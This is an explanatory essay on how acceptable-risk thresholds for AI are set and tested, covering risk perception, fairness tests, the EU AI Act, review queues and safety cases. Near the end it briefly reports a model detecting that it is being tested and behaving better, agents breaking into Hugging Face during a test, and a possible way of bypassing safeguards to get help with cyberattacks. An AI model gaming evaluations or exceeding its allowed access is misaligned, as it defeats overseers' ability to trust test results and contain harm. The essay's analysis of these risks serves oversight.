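The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote *Acceptable Risk*, asked people directly about risk instead of inferring their views from accident records. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, describes a study in which people rated about 90 activities and technologies. They saw dynamite as deadly but fairly controllable, and nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfairly distributed and potentially catastrophic. Cars raised few of these concerns, although they kill far more people.

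Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, compared how different groups ranked 30 hazards. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of students put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths a year. The public could also estimate deaths reasonably well when asked, but their idea of risk included other things, especially how much dread a hazard caused and how little was known about it.

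Some of these considerations are good reasons to treat two risks with equal death rates differently. It matters morally whether people chose a risk and whether those who bear it get anything in return. Dread is a less reliable guide because it can come from vivid news coverage. Unfamiliarity is a reason for caution when a new technology has a short safety record, but people may go on fearing the technology after the evidence has improved.

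Slovic also argued that an accident can matter for what it reveals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but had enormous social consequences because people took it as a sign that the industry did not understand its own reactors. The Waymo cars that drove into a construction closure also hit nobody, but California still had reason to treat the incident as evidence about how the software handles road workers.

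### The case for experts

Supporters of expert decisions can argue that they save more lives. Suppose a health service has £10 million to spend on safety. It could reduce a risk that frightens people, at £5 million for each death prevented, or a less frightening one, at £500,000. The first choice saves 2 people and the second saves 20. If the health service follows public fear, 18 more people die, and their families will probably never know that spending the money differently would have saved them.

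A cost-based rule also treats people equally in one important sense, because it gives each person's life the same weight whether or not they can organise a campaign. Public meetings favour people with free time and strong opinions. Patients who would benefit from a new diagnostic model are unlikely to attend, since most do not yet know they will be ill.

Minimising total harm can also be defended as fair. If self-interested people who cared only about survival had to choose a rule before knowing who they would be, they would choose the one with the lowest average risk, because it would give each of them the best odds. And experts who use an explicit method can be held to it. When a regulator publishes its reasoning, a court or a rival expert can find mistakes in it, which is difficult when a decision rests on a vote.

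### The case for participation

Supporters of participation reply that expert estimates already contain value judgements, as Lynn's interviews with industry and government scientists suggest. The choice of experts can therefore partly determine the answer, even if every expert is honest.

The people affected may also know facts that the experts don't. Claimants could tell a benefits office that its letters arrive after the deadline for objecting, and night nurses could tell a hospital that nobody answers a certain alarm after midnight. An analysis that leaves out such facts will underestimate the risk, even if its calculations are careful.

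In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that supposedly objective risk categories reflect choices about what to name, measure and address. In their view, treating AI risk as a technical problem favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and remedy. A company could halve its model's error rate without giving the people it wrongly refuses any way to appeal.

Participation can also correct a bad incentive. A vendor gains from every sale and usually bears little of the harm, so it is likely to be lenient in judging which risks are acceptable, even when nobody is acting in bad faith.

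Experts are better placed than the public to work out which option prevents the most deaths, but they have no special authority to decide how many extra pedestrian deaths would be too many in exchange for fewer driver deaths. It would be sensible for the public or its representatives to set the limits and for experts to test systems against them. This division cannot be perfect, because experts' estimates also involve judgement, but experts can publish their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

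### Hansson's test for imposing risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up risks and benefits across a population, because the total can hide who bears the risk. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. If this right were absolute, ordinary life would be impossible. Nobody could drive, since every driver puts strangers in danger.

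Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each also gets to travel. Someone who never drives still benefits from food deliveries and ambulances. The benefit need not come from the same act as the risk, so one person cannot veto every car journey.

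Road workers might pass this test for robotaxis if the cars make the workers' own journeys safer and the operator keeps them out of construction zones. The Dutch families whom officials wrongly accused of fraud would fail it, because losing a home over a gap in the paperwork far outweighed what they gained, as all taxpayers do, from a benefits system that catches fraud.

Hansson's test is demanding but not very precise. It does not specify what a person's position should be compared with, or how much the "system" whose benefits count should include. A company could therefore claim that almost any risk is part of an economy that makes everyone richer. The test gives decision-makers a question to answer, but people would still have to judge what is fair, and it does not specify who those people should be.

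### The York assurance argument

Researchers at the University of York have built questions like Hansson's into a safety case. According to Habli, its main claim is that benefits, tolerable residual risk and tolerable limits on human autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Making patients go through a system they cannot refuse, for example, limits their autonomy.

The assessors first identify the people affected and record the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for each group. They then have to show that the system benefits the people it is meant to, does no unjustified harm, and does not unduly restrict anyone's autonomy. Next, they look at the groups across all three records and have to eliminate problematic combinations, such as a group that carries the risk and gets no benefit. They also have to show that the system does not entrench existing inequality. Habli wants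 the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in reasoning about trade-offs.

Suppose an emergency department sees 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 do not speak the local language well. Nurses assess how urgent each case is, and 1 per cent of patients in each group wait dangerously long. The hospital is considering a model that would halve this rate for fluent speakers but double it for the others, because it misreads how they describe their symptoms.

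| Who assesses the patients | Dangerous delays, 9,000 fluent speakers | Dangerous delays, 1,000 other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses assess everyone | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| The model assesses everyone | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| The model assesses fluent speakers, nurses assess the others | 45 | 10 | 55 |

Using the model for everyone cuts dangerous delays by 35 per cent, but it would fail the York argument because the 1,000 patients bear more risk, get no benefit and cannot opt out. If many of them are migrants who already receive worse care, the model also deepens an existing inequality. Based on the hospital's figures, it would be better for nurses to keep assessing the patients whom the model serves badly. This option results in the fewest delays and leaves neither group worse off, though it takes more of the nurses' time than using the model for everyone.

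The claim that measurement cannot settle questions of fairness needs a qualification, because measurement largely settled this case. People with quite different ideas of fairness can agree on an option that is affordable and better for everybody.

The disagreement returns if the third option is impossible, perhaps because the patients whom the model serves badly have a condition that nobody can detect when they arrive. The hospital must then choose between 100 delays without the model and 65 with it, knowing that the model would mean 10 more delays in the smaller group. A patient who did not know which group they were in would prefer the model, since it lowers their chance of a dangerous delay from 1 per cent to 0.65 per cent, but one who knew that they had the condition could fairly ask why their risk should double for other people's benefit.

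The York argument has no formula for weighing 45 people against 10, and its central word, "equitable", is open to interpretation. A hospital that wanted the model could write a weak justification and call the result fair. But it would have to state in writing which patients lose and why. A regulator or a patients' group could challenge that reasoning, which they could not do if the hospital reported only a single figure of 35 per cent fewer delays.

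### Who sets the limits in law

Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in aviation, nuclear power, food and medicines, while companies have to prove that they meet the standard. Nuclear operators, for example, need a licence to build or run a plant, and regulators inspect the plant afterwards.

Even experts facing similar hazards set different limits. Behrens and Özcan report that the American limit for reactor failure is one in 10,000 reactor-years, while the French limit is ten times stricter. Differences between the two countries' reactors may explain some of the gap, but it is also what one would expect if the regulators agreed on much of the physics and differed over how much risk to allow.

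A government decision still needs a proper procedure. In June 2026, an American export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited a possible way to bypass the safeguards and get help with cyberattacks, which Anthropic disputed. According to Domino and Weedon, the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and later lifted the restrictions. Outsiders had no stated limit to check either decision against.

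In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published the main American guidance on managing AI risk, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework expressly does not prescribe a risk tolerance but leaves others to set it, defining the term as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It does advise organisations to safely stop developing or deploying a system when the risks are unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already happening.

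NIST has good reason not to set a single limit on acceptable risk, since none could suit both a film recommender and a dosing model. But its definition of risk tolerance works best for an organisation that bears the risk itself. A benefits office, for example, may readily accept a risk that falls on its claimants.

### The provider's judgement under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medical devices, recruitment, emergency triage and decisions about public benefits. *Article 9* requires risk management throughout a system's life. It also requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable".

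The article does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, makes the first judgement because the duty falls on it. It must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. For most systems outside regulated products, the provider also assesses its own compliance. National authorities can intervene later if they find that a system presents a risk, even if it meets the Act's requirements.

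*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a legal critique of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, supported amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. These tied risk management and acceptability more clearly to what is reasonable. The final article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, but it does not require the judgement of acceptability itself to be reasonable. A court therefore has less basis for assessing a provider that sets a generous limit on risk and meets it.

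People who use the system are a further safeguard. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. The provider can build in the oversight measures or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the resulting division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. For example, a nurse can act on a provider's on-screen warning only if the hospital gives the nurse enough time.

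Some deployers must also assess how a system could affect people's rights before they first use it. *Article 27* applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the authority that supervises the market.

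A public hospital that used the triage model would have to carry out this assessment, but it probably wouldn't have to for its heparin software, which would normally count as high-risk under the Act's separate route for regulated products such as medical devices. This difference depends little on how badly either system could hurt a patient.

The assessment could have helped in a case like the Dutch benefits scandal, because officials would have had to write down which families the model might harm and how they could object. But the article does not require the deployer to conclude that the risk is acceptable, to abandon the system if it is not, or to consult the people affected. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, suggests only that deployers could involve those people where appropriate.

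### Rules that do not yet apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as triage and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities.

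Standards matter here because a provider that follows an official one is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards, on quality management. If later standards specify how to judge residual risk, their drafting committees will make part of a decision that legislators left open.

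Older systems get further relief. A vendor that first sells a triage model in November 2027 can keep selling it to private clinics without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. For some patients, protection will therefore depend on when the vendor first sold the model.

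The amendments make bias easier to detect by allowing deployers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for it. A hospital that records no such data may never learn that its model fails one ethnic group more often than others. The new provision does not require deployers to check for bias.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the amendments from the other direction. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provide more time. Both criticisms can be right, since a provider may face heavy paperwork and still be free to choose the number that matters most to patients.

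### Proposals for public panels

Some researchers want the people affected to help set the threshold for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for public input into risk criteria, including panels that bring together different interests. Such a panel can need many members. One engineering standard for self-driving cars lists drivers, passengers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the groups to consider.

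There is little evidence on how well panels set limits for AI risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite research in which involving affected people led to definitions of the problem that were fairer and better suited to its setting, but they note that methods for doing this systematically remain limited or little used. A fairer definition is useful, though it is not evidence that the resulting system hurts fewer people.

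In 2019, two citizens' juries in England considered whether to give up some of an AI system's accuracy in order to get explanations of its decisions. Researchers in Manchester ran the juries with the UK's data protection regulator. The 36 jurors, all members of the public, heard from experts and deliberated for several days. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, such as diagnosing strokes, but gave explanations at least equal weight in recruitment and criminal justice.

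The juries show that members of the public can weigh a technical trade-off and give different answers for different uses, which suggests that they don't simply fear new technology. But they were advising on a hypothetical choice that affected nobody. A panel with real power would attract lobbying, and its members might be more cautious if they expected to be blamed for a death.

A hospital could convene a panel on the triage model before seeing the test results. It could select members at random, reserve extra places for patients who do not speak the language well, and ask the panel how large a gap between groups it would tolerate and in exchange for what. Managers would have to follow the panel's answer or publish their reasons for rejecting it. Running two separate panels with the same evidence would show how much the answer depends on who the members are.

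## Setting and testing thresholds inside a decision process

After a panel or regulator decides how many missed patients are acceptable, someone at the hospital still has to choose the score at which the software alerts a nurse. The hospital then needs evidence that it is staying within the limit, and a manager has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

### When to raise an alert

Suppose a warning model estimates that a patient has a probability p of deteriorating. If it raises an alert and the patient stays well, the hospital bears the cost of a false alarm, C_FP (FP stands for false positive). If there is no alert and the patient deteriorates, the hospital bears the cost of a miss, C_FN (false negative). The expected cost of an alert is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of silence is p × C_FN. Raising the alert is the cheaper choice when

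p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the decision threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. Among 20 patients who each have that risk, alerting for all of them would produce 19 false alarms and prevent one miss, so the total harm is the same with or without the alerts.

This calculation leaves out the time nurses spend on each alert, whether it is true or false. If that time adds a cost of 1 per alert in the same units, the expected cost of an alert rises to 1 + (1 − p), and the threshold becomes (1 + 1)/(1 + 19), or 10 per cent. Patients whose risk is between 5 and 10 per cent no longer get an alert, although their risk has not changed.

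The formula requires true probabilities, and a model's scores may not be accurate. If patients with a score of 0.10 actually deteriorate 20 per cent of the time, a threshold of 0.10 leaves out people for whom an alert would be justified. The hospital can check this by grouping past patients by score and counting how many in each group deteriorated. The ratio of 19 is a judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss, so the hospital cannot check it against these counts.

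### The best setting may still be too dangerous

Suppose that 200 of the hospital's 10,000 patients will deteriorate, as in the earlier example, and that the hospital has decided to miss no more than 15 of them. The nurses have time to answer about 480 alerts. Below that number they act on 98 per cent, and above it some alerts go unanswered. The hospital tries three thresholds:

| Threshold | Alerts | Deteriorating patients flagged | True alerts acted on | Patients missed |
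|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 340 | 170 | 98% | 33 |
| 10% | 435 | 184 | 98% | 20 |
| 5% | 545 | 192 | 88% | 31 |

The 10 per cent threshold misses the fewest patients and has the lowest total cost, but it still misses five more than the hospital allows. Lowering the threshold increases the number missed, because the model flags more of the right patients but the nurses reach fewer of them. If no threshold between those tested meets the hospital's limit, the hospital has to add another safeguard or not use the model.

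The formula finds the threshold with the lowest expected loss but sets no limit on harm, so an optimal threshold can leave an unacceptable residual risk. Under *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, a prohibited or irreversible harm likewise does not become acceptable just because its expected loss is small.

A second safeguard would have to find at least five of the 20 missed patients. Suppose an extra ward round finds 80 per cent of deteriorating patients when nurses do it without the model. The round will find 16 of the 20 if it and the model fail independently, but it might find none if they tend to miss the same patients. *R-BED* recommends assuming the full range of possible overlap unless there is evidence of independence. If one check misses 10 per cent of cases and the other misses 20 per cent, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent.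 The hospital can narrow this range by testing the ward round on patients the model has missed.

Patients may also be unsafe without the model. If nurses miss 40 patients without it, the hospital already exceeds its limit, and the model would halve that number. The hospital might reasonably use the model while it arranges the ward rounds. But it should record that it is temporarily accepting a risk above its limit, and not lower its standard to match what the model can do.

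### Review when the queue is long

Many organisations let an AI system settle routine cases and send doubtful ones to a person. The threshold for review then has to take account of how many cases are already waiting. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, worked out the cheapest rule for such a system. It sends a case to a person when

c(s) ≥ h + w,

where c(s) is the expected cost of letting the AI decide a case with risk score s, h is the direct cost of a review, and w is the cost of the delay that one more review imposes on the cases behind it.

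In their simulation of online content moderation, c(s) is 50s² when the AI is working normally, and a review costs 2. If an extra case delays nobody, w is 0 and the threshold is 0.20. If the queue is long enough to raise w to 6, the threshold rises to 0.40, so the AI decides cases that a person would have checked if the queue were shorter.

A longer queue raises the threshold, but a deteriorating model lowers it. In the simulation, deterioration doubles c(s) to 100s², so the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.14 with no queue, or from 0.40 to 0.28 with the long one. More cases go to people because the AI's decisions have become riskier.

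This second result depends on Wang and Rachev's assumption that the increase in risk from a degraded model outweighs the extra congestion. A degraded model sends more work to reviewers, which lengthens the queue and raises w. If w rose from 6 to 14, the threshold would be back at 0.40, and if it rose further, people would review fewer cases even though the model had become worse. Wang and Rachev consider their assumption typical where an error is far worse than a delay.

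Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show what can happen when congestion wins. Unlike Wang and Rachev, they allow for reviewers who miss some errors. In their model, a reviewer checks an AI draft only if its probability of containing an error is above

θ / (κ × K),

where θ is the cost of the delay that review time causes, κ is how effective the review is, and K is the cost of an error that escapes. In one example, risky drafts become more common and take up more of the reviewers' time. The cost of delay roughly triples, and the threshold rises from 11 to 33 per cent. A draft with a 20 per cent chance of error, which a reviewer would have checked before, now goes through unread.

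The drafts that reviewers do check are also less safe. In the model, a reviewer stops once the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold, so in the busier setting a draft can pass review and still have a 33 per cent chance of containing an error. That risk could be far beyond what a hospital or its patients would accept, even though the reviewers are minimising total cost and are neither lazy nor too trusting.

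An organisation can prevent this by putting a ceiling on the review threshold, however long the queue gets. Wang and Rachev prove that this works only if reviewers can handle the average number of cases above the ceiling. Suppose a pharmacist can check 160 orders a day, and 100 need review on days when the model works normally and 300 on days when it has degraded. If it is degraded one day in five, the average is 140 and the pharmacist can keep up in the long run. If it is degraded two days in five, the average is 180 and no adjustment of the threshold will help. The hospital must hire someone, send fewer orders through the system or accept more risk.

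Even an average of 140 unchecked orders per degraded day may be too many for a hospital. Five such days in a row would leave 700, which would take the pharmacist almost 12 normal days to clear. A patient who needs heparin today can't wait that long, though the same delay may be acceptable in content moderation.

Wang and Rachev's simulation is weak evidence of how much money a flexible threshold saves. They report costs 55 per cent lower than with a fixed threshold. But with the fixed threshold, an average of only 0.22 cases were in review at a time, which means that reviewers received about 3 per cent of all cases and were almost idle. A lower fixed threshold would have been a fairer comparison. Most of the saving came from responding to the queue. Responding to the model's condition as well cut costs by only another 4 per cent, although it reduced the rate of severe errors from 4.7 to 2.5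 per cent.

The simulated system also always has correct information about whether the model has degraded, but a real organisation has to find this out, largely from its reviewers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns how reliable a model's stated confidence is. The system receives the correct answer only for cases it sends to an expert, and only after the expert has worked through the queue. Its algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's reliability at each level of confidence, so it keeps consulting experts until it has good evidence that it can stop. If the model might get worse later, the organisation should also keep reviewing a random sample of cases where the model is confident, so that reviewers can notice when that confidence stops being justified.

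### What a clean test record proves

A hospital may want to know whether a system meets its risk limit before using it on patients. Suppose the system passes n tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 per cent. To support a limit of one in a million, the system would need about 3 million clean tests.

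Small tests give much weaker bounds. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) proposes a protocol for evaluating AI and reports a check with no failures in 20 trials, which gave an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the failure rate. The check passed because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20 per cent in advance. They rightly present the result as an upper bound rather than as proof that the failure rate is zero.

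A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n. Requiring a clean record would also reject many systems that are safe enough. A system with a failure rate of one in two million uses, half the limit of one in a million, would still have a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3 million tests.

If a tester wants to estimate the failure rate and not just set an upper bound on it, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an approximate margin of error of z√(p/n), where p is the failure rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Measuring a rate of about one in 1,000 to within 0.2 in 1,000 would take about 96,000 randomly chosen cases.

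The amount of evidence needed also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the reasoning behind the alert threshold to the decision to release a model. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a regulator should allow release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are no more than 1 to 100. Suppose the regulator initially considers it equally likely that the model is unsafe and does harm in 1 per cent of tests, or is safe and does harm in 0.5 per cent. It would need 915 tests, all without harm, to reach those odds. If the two rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it would need about 92,000.

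### When the bound fails

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent and that they represent real use. Testers often write many versions of the same question, and a model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ measures how similar the results for those versions are. With 25 versions of each question and a ρ of 0.1, 10,000 tests provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The bound weakens from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

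Published results often omit the data a reader needs to make this correction. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

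Unrepresentative tests can be a worse problem than repetitive ones. Suppose the heparin software passes 10,000 tests, all with the patient's weight filled in. On the ward, the weight is missing in 2 per cent of cases, and the software always recommends a dangerous dose for them. The real failure rate is 2 per cent, 67 times the bound, and a million more tests with the weight filled in would not reveal it. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is to be expected of tests designed to imitate attackers, and they may still represent real attacks well. But passing them is not enough to show that a chatbot is safe in ordinary use.

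The bound also depends on how failures are scored. If an automatic grader detects only half of them, the true bound is 6 in 10,000 rather than 3 in 10,000. Updating the model can make old results irrelevant, so a company that releases a new version every month may never finish 3 million tests on any version. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, in which case the test results are no longer evidence of how it behaves in use.

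Where 3 million tests are impossible, testers can sometimes learn more from harder ones. In an invented example of Kaur's, a team of experts could make an unsafe model misbehave 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the unsafe model misbehaved on one ordinary prompt in 1,000 and the safe one half as often, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without misbehaviour to lower the odds as much. The team must first show that it can make a model known to be unsafe misbehave, because otherwise its failure with the new model is little evidence that the model is safe.

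A company can also test two safeguards separately. About 3,000 tests of each without a failure would support a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 for each. If they fail independently, both will fail together no more than once in a million. This approach takes 6,000 tests instead of 3 million, but it depends on the assumption of independence. If the safeguards share a weakness, they might fail together as often as once in 1,000. The company therefore has to explain in a safety case why this would not happen.

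### Building a safety case

British regulators first formally required safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to build safety cases for AI from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence establishes a fact, as a test result does, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

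The hospital could start from the claim that its dosing software is acceptably safe for adult inpatients when a pharmacist checks every order. It would define "acceptably safe" as no more than one serious bleed per 50,000 recommendations. The present rate is one in 20,000, so no honest argument can support the claim yet. The hospital decides to set a maximum rate on its infusion pumps, which it expects to block 60 per cent of the overdoses that get past the other checks. The estimated rate is then

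0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 in 50,000.

Each number needs its own evidence. To show that pharmacists miss no more than one overdose in ten, for example, the hospital could plant 29 realistic overdoses among their orders. If they caught all 29, the 95 per cent upper bound on their miss rate would be just under 10 per cent. The hospital also has to justify multiplying the numbers. If the pumps block mostly the very large overdoses, which pharmacists already catch, they will stop far fewer than 60 per cent of the overdoses that pharmacists miss. A reviewer who raised this objection would ask the hospital to test the pumps on overdoses that pharmacists had missed. And since the estimate only just meets the limit, any underestimate of the risk would mean that the true risk exceeds it.

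Feakins and colleagues stress that work on a safety case should begin when development begins and continue until the system is retired. It should start with a list of hazards and a decision on acceptable risk. A company that writes the case just before release has an incentive to look for evidence that supports a decision it has already made. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety".

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about safety cases for AI. Many relied on the claim that a system was no worse than some baseline, but did not define how much worse would be too much or state whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. At most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after release.

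### One human evaluator and one AI evaluator

Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a pilot system for evaluating tenders, the bids that companies submit for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently and then discuss any differences. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaces one of the scorers. It receives the bid and the scoring rules but no past decisions, so that it cannot copy them.

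There are no correct scores to compare the AI's with, only the judgements of people who sometimes disagree. The safety case therefore relies on marginal risk, and its main claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, the two human evaluators were inconsistent with each other 3.0 per cent of the time, and the human and the AI 2.8 per cent. The second rate was also below the 5 per cent limit that the researchers had set in advance. They conclude that the AI can be safely adopted.

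The result supports only the claim that, on these 200 tenders, GPT-4o disagreed with a person about as often as a second person did. The study is too small to show that the AI is better. If the rates are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. If the two sets of results are also treated as independent, the data are consistent with the AI doing anywhere from about 3 percentage points better than the human pair to about 3 points worse. Lee and colleagues report that the 2.8 per cent rate was below the limit with 95 per cent confidence, but if it represents five or six tenders in 200, an exact calculation puts the upper bound slightly above 5 per cent. The rates may instead be averages of many scores within each tender, in which case the estimates could be more precise.

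Lee and colleagues also do not make clear what the 5 per cent limit applies to. They introduce it as a limit on the difference between the two processes, but later compare it with the 2.8 per cent, the new process's total rate of inconsistency. A limit on the total would allow inconsistency to rise from the present 3 per cent to 5 per cent, while a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference would allow it to rise to 8 per cent.

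The main problem is that evaluators can agree and still be wrong, which testing more tenders would not solve. Suppose both evaluators favour well-written bids over cheaper, better ones from small companies. They would agree almost perfectly and choose the wrong supplier. An AI with the same preference would look more reliable than one that chose the better bids. The researchers also measured fairness, but they report a figure only for inconsistency, so a reader has little basis for judging the claim that the process is fair.

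The pilot may also work differently in practice. The evaluators in the test scored each tender independently, but in use the AI is supposed to help the remaining evaluator by giving its assessments and reasons. If that person reads them before deciding, automation bias could bring the two scores closer together, which would count as an improvement under the monitoring that Lee and colleagues recommend. Real bidders could also learn to write for the AI, and a test on synthetic tenders is unlikely to reveal this.

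These results justify a further trial in which two people still make each decision and the AI scores the same real tenders without showing them its answers. Independent experts could then examine a sample of cases where all three agreed, as well as those where they did not. The government could also plant tenders with known faults, such as a missing safety certificate, to provide some of the right answers that the first test lacked.

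### Testing whether decision-makers understand the case

An official who read only the summary of the tender case would see a lower rate of inconsistency, a limit the system met and a recommendation to adopt the system. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that safety cases can become detached from the understanding needed for responsible decisions. Teams work under growing time pressure, and AI can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody involved understands them.

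In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose asking decision-makers to show that they understand what they are approving. The person responsible would write a Personal Understanding Statement covering the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision, and why they are making it rather than a different one. For each of these, they would have to show that they can follow the reasoning, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge the reasoning, and say how it would need to be revised.

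In some of the proposed tests, a decision-maker might have to put part of the argument into their own words, defend it without help from an AI, or respond to a plausible but logically flawed argument written by a machine. They would also keep a list of what they do not understand and record whether the decision depends on it. A hospital director need not know how a neural network calculates a dose if only the test results matter to the decision. But a director who did not know whether the pharmacists' catch rate came from day or night shifts would have to find out, give a good reason for trusting someone else's judgement, or postpone the decision.

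Barrett and colleagues tried the method over 12 weeks on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. A team of four played the experts who build the case and the manager who decides. They found serious objections to the original plan that they could not answer, so they scaled the decision back from deploying the agent to paying for better controls and more evidence. This suggests the analysis can change a decision, although the team had no product to sell and no customer deadline.

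The tests are designed for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions or whether companies would simply coach their managers to give the right answers. Researchers could find out by giving managers a mix of sound safety cases and cases with planted flaws, then checking whether those who pass the tests reject more of the flawed cases without rejecting more of the sound ones. One suitable question, already in the tender case, is whether the 5 per cent limit applies to the new process's inconsistency or to the difference from the old one.

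## Risk limits for the most capable general-purpose models

Unlike the government that tested GPT-4o on tenders, a developer that releases a general-purpose model does not know what the model will be used for or who will check its output. Hospitals, banks, students and criminals may all use it in different settings, and the developer has to make one release decision for all of them. Companies call the most capable of these models "frontier" models.

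Developers have focused on a few catastrophic harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon or on a power grid, and assessed whether a model makes them much more likely. This is more manageable than assessing every use, but it leaves individual institutions to deal with smaller harms, such as an overdose in a hospital.

Past accidents are of little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe. By the same calculation as for clean test records, even if frontier models had a 63 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of three years without one. Most of a three-year record would also come from models weaker than those now on sale. Airlines became safer partly by learning from crashes, but AI developers might get no second chance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that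 some harms from AI could be global or irreversible.

Models can also be dangerous before release, because developers run them on their own computers to train and test them. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. The developer is therefore the first deployer of its own model, and a limit that applies only at release does not cover the risks from this earlier use.

### Ability as a stand-in for risk

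*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds as limits a developer could use. A developer can check a capability threshold by giving the model tasks, such as finding a previously unknown software flaw. A risk threshold might require that a model raise the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack by no more than one percentage point. To check that, the developer would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would get past the model's safeguards, and how well the victims would defend themselves.

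Some rules use an even rougher measure of risk, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic" risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such figures only for an initial screen to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because developers can calculate them before training starts, but they are a poor measure of danger.

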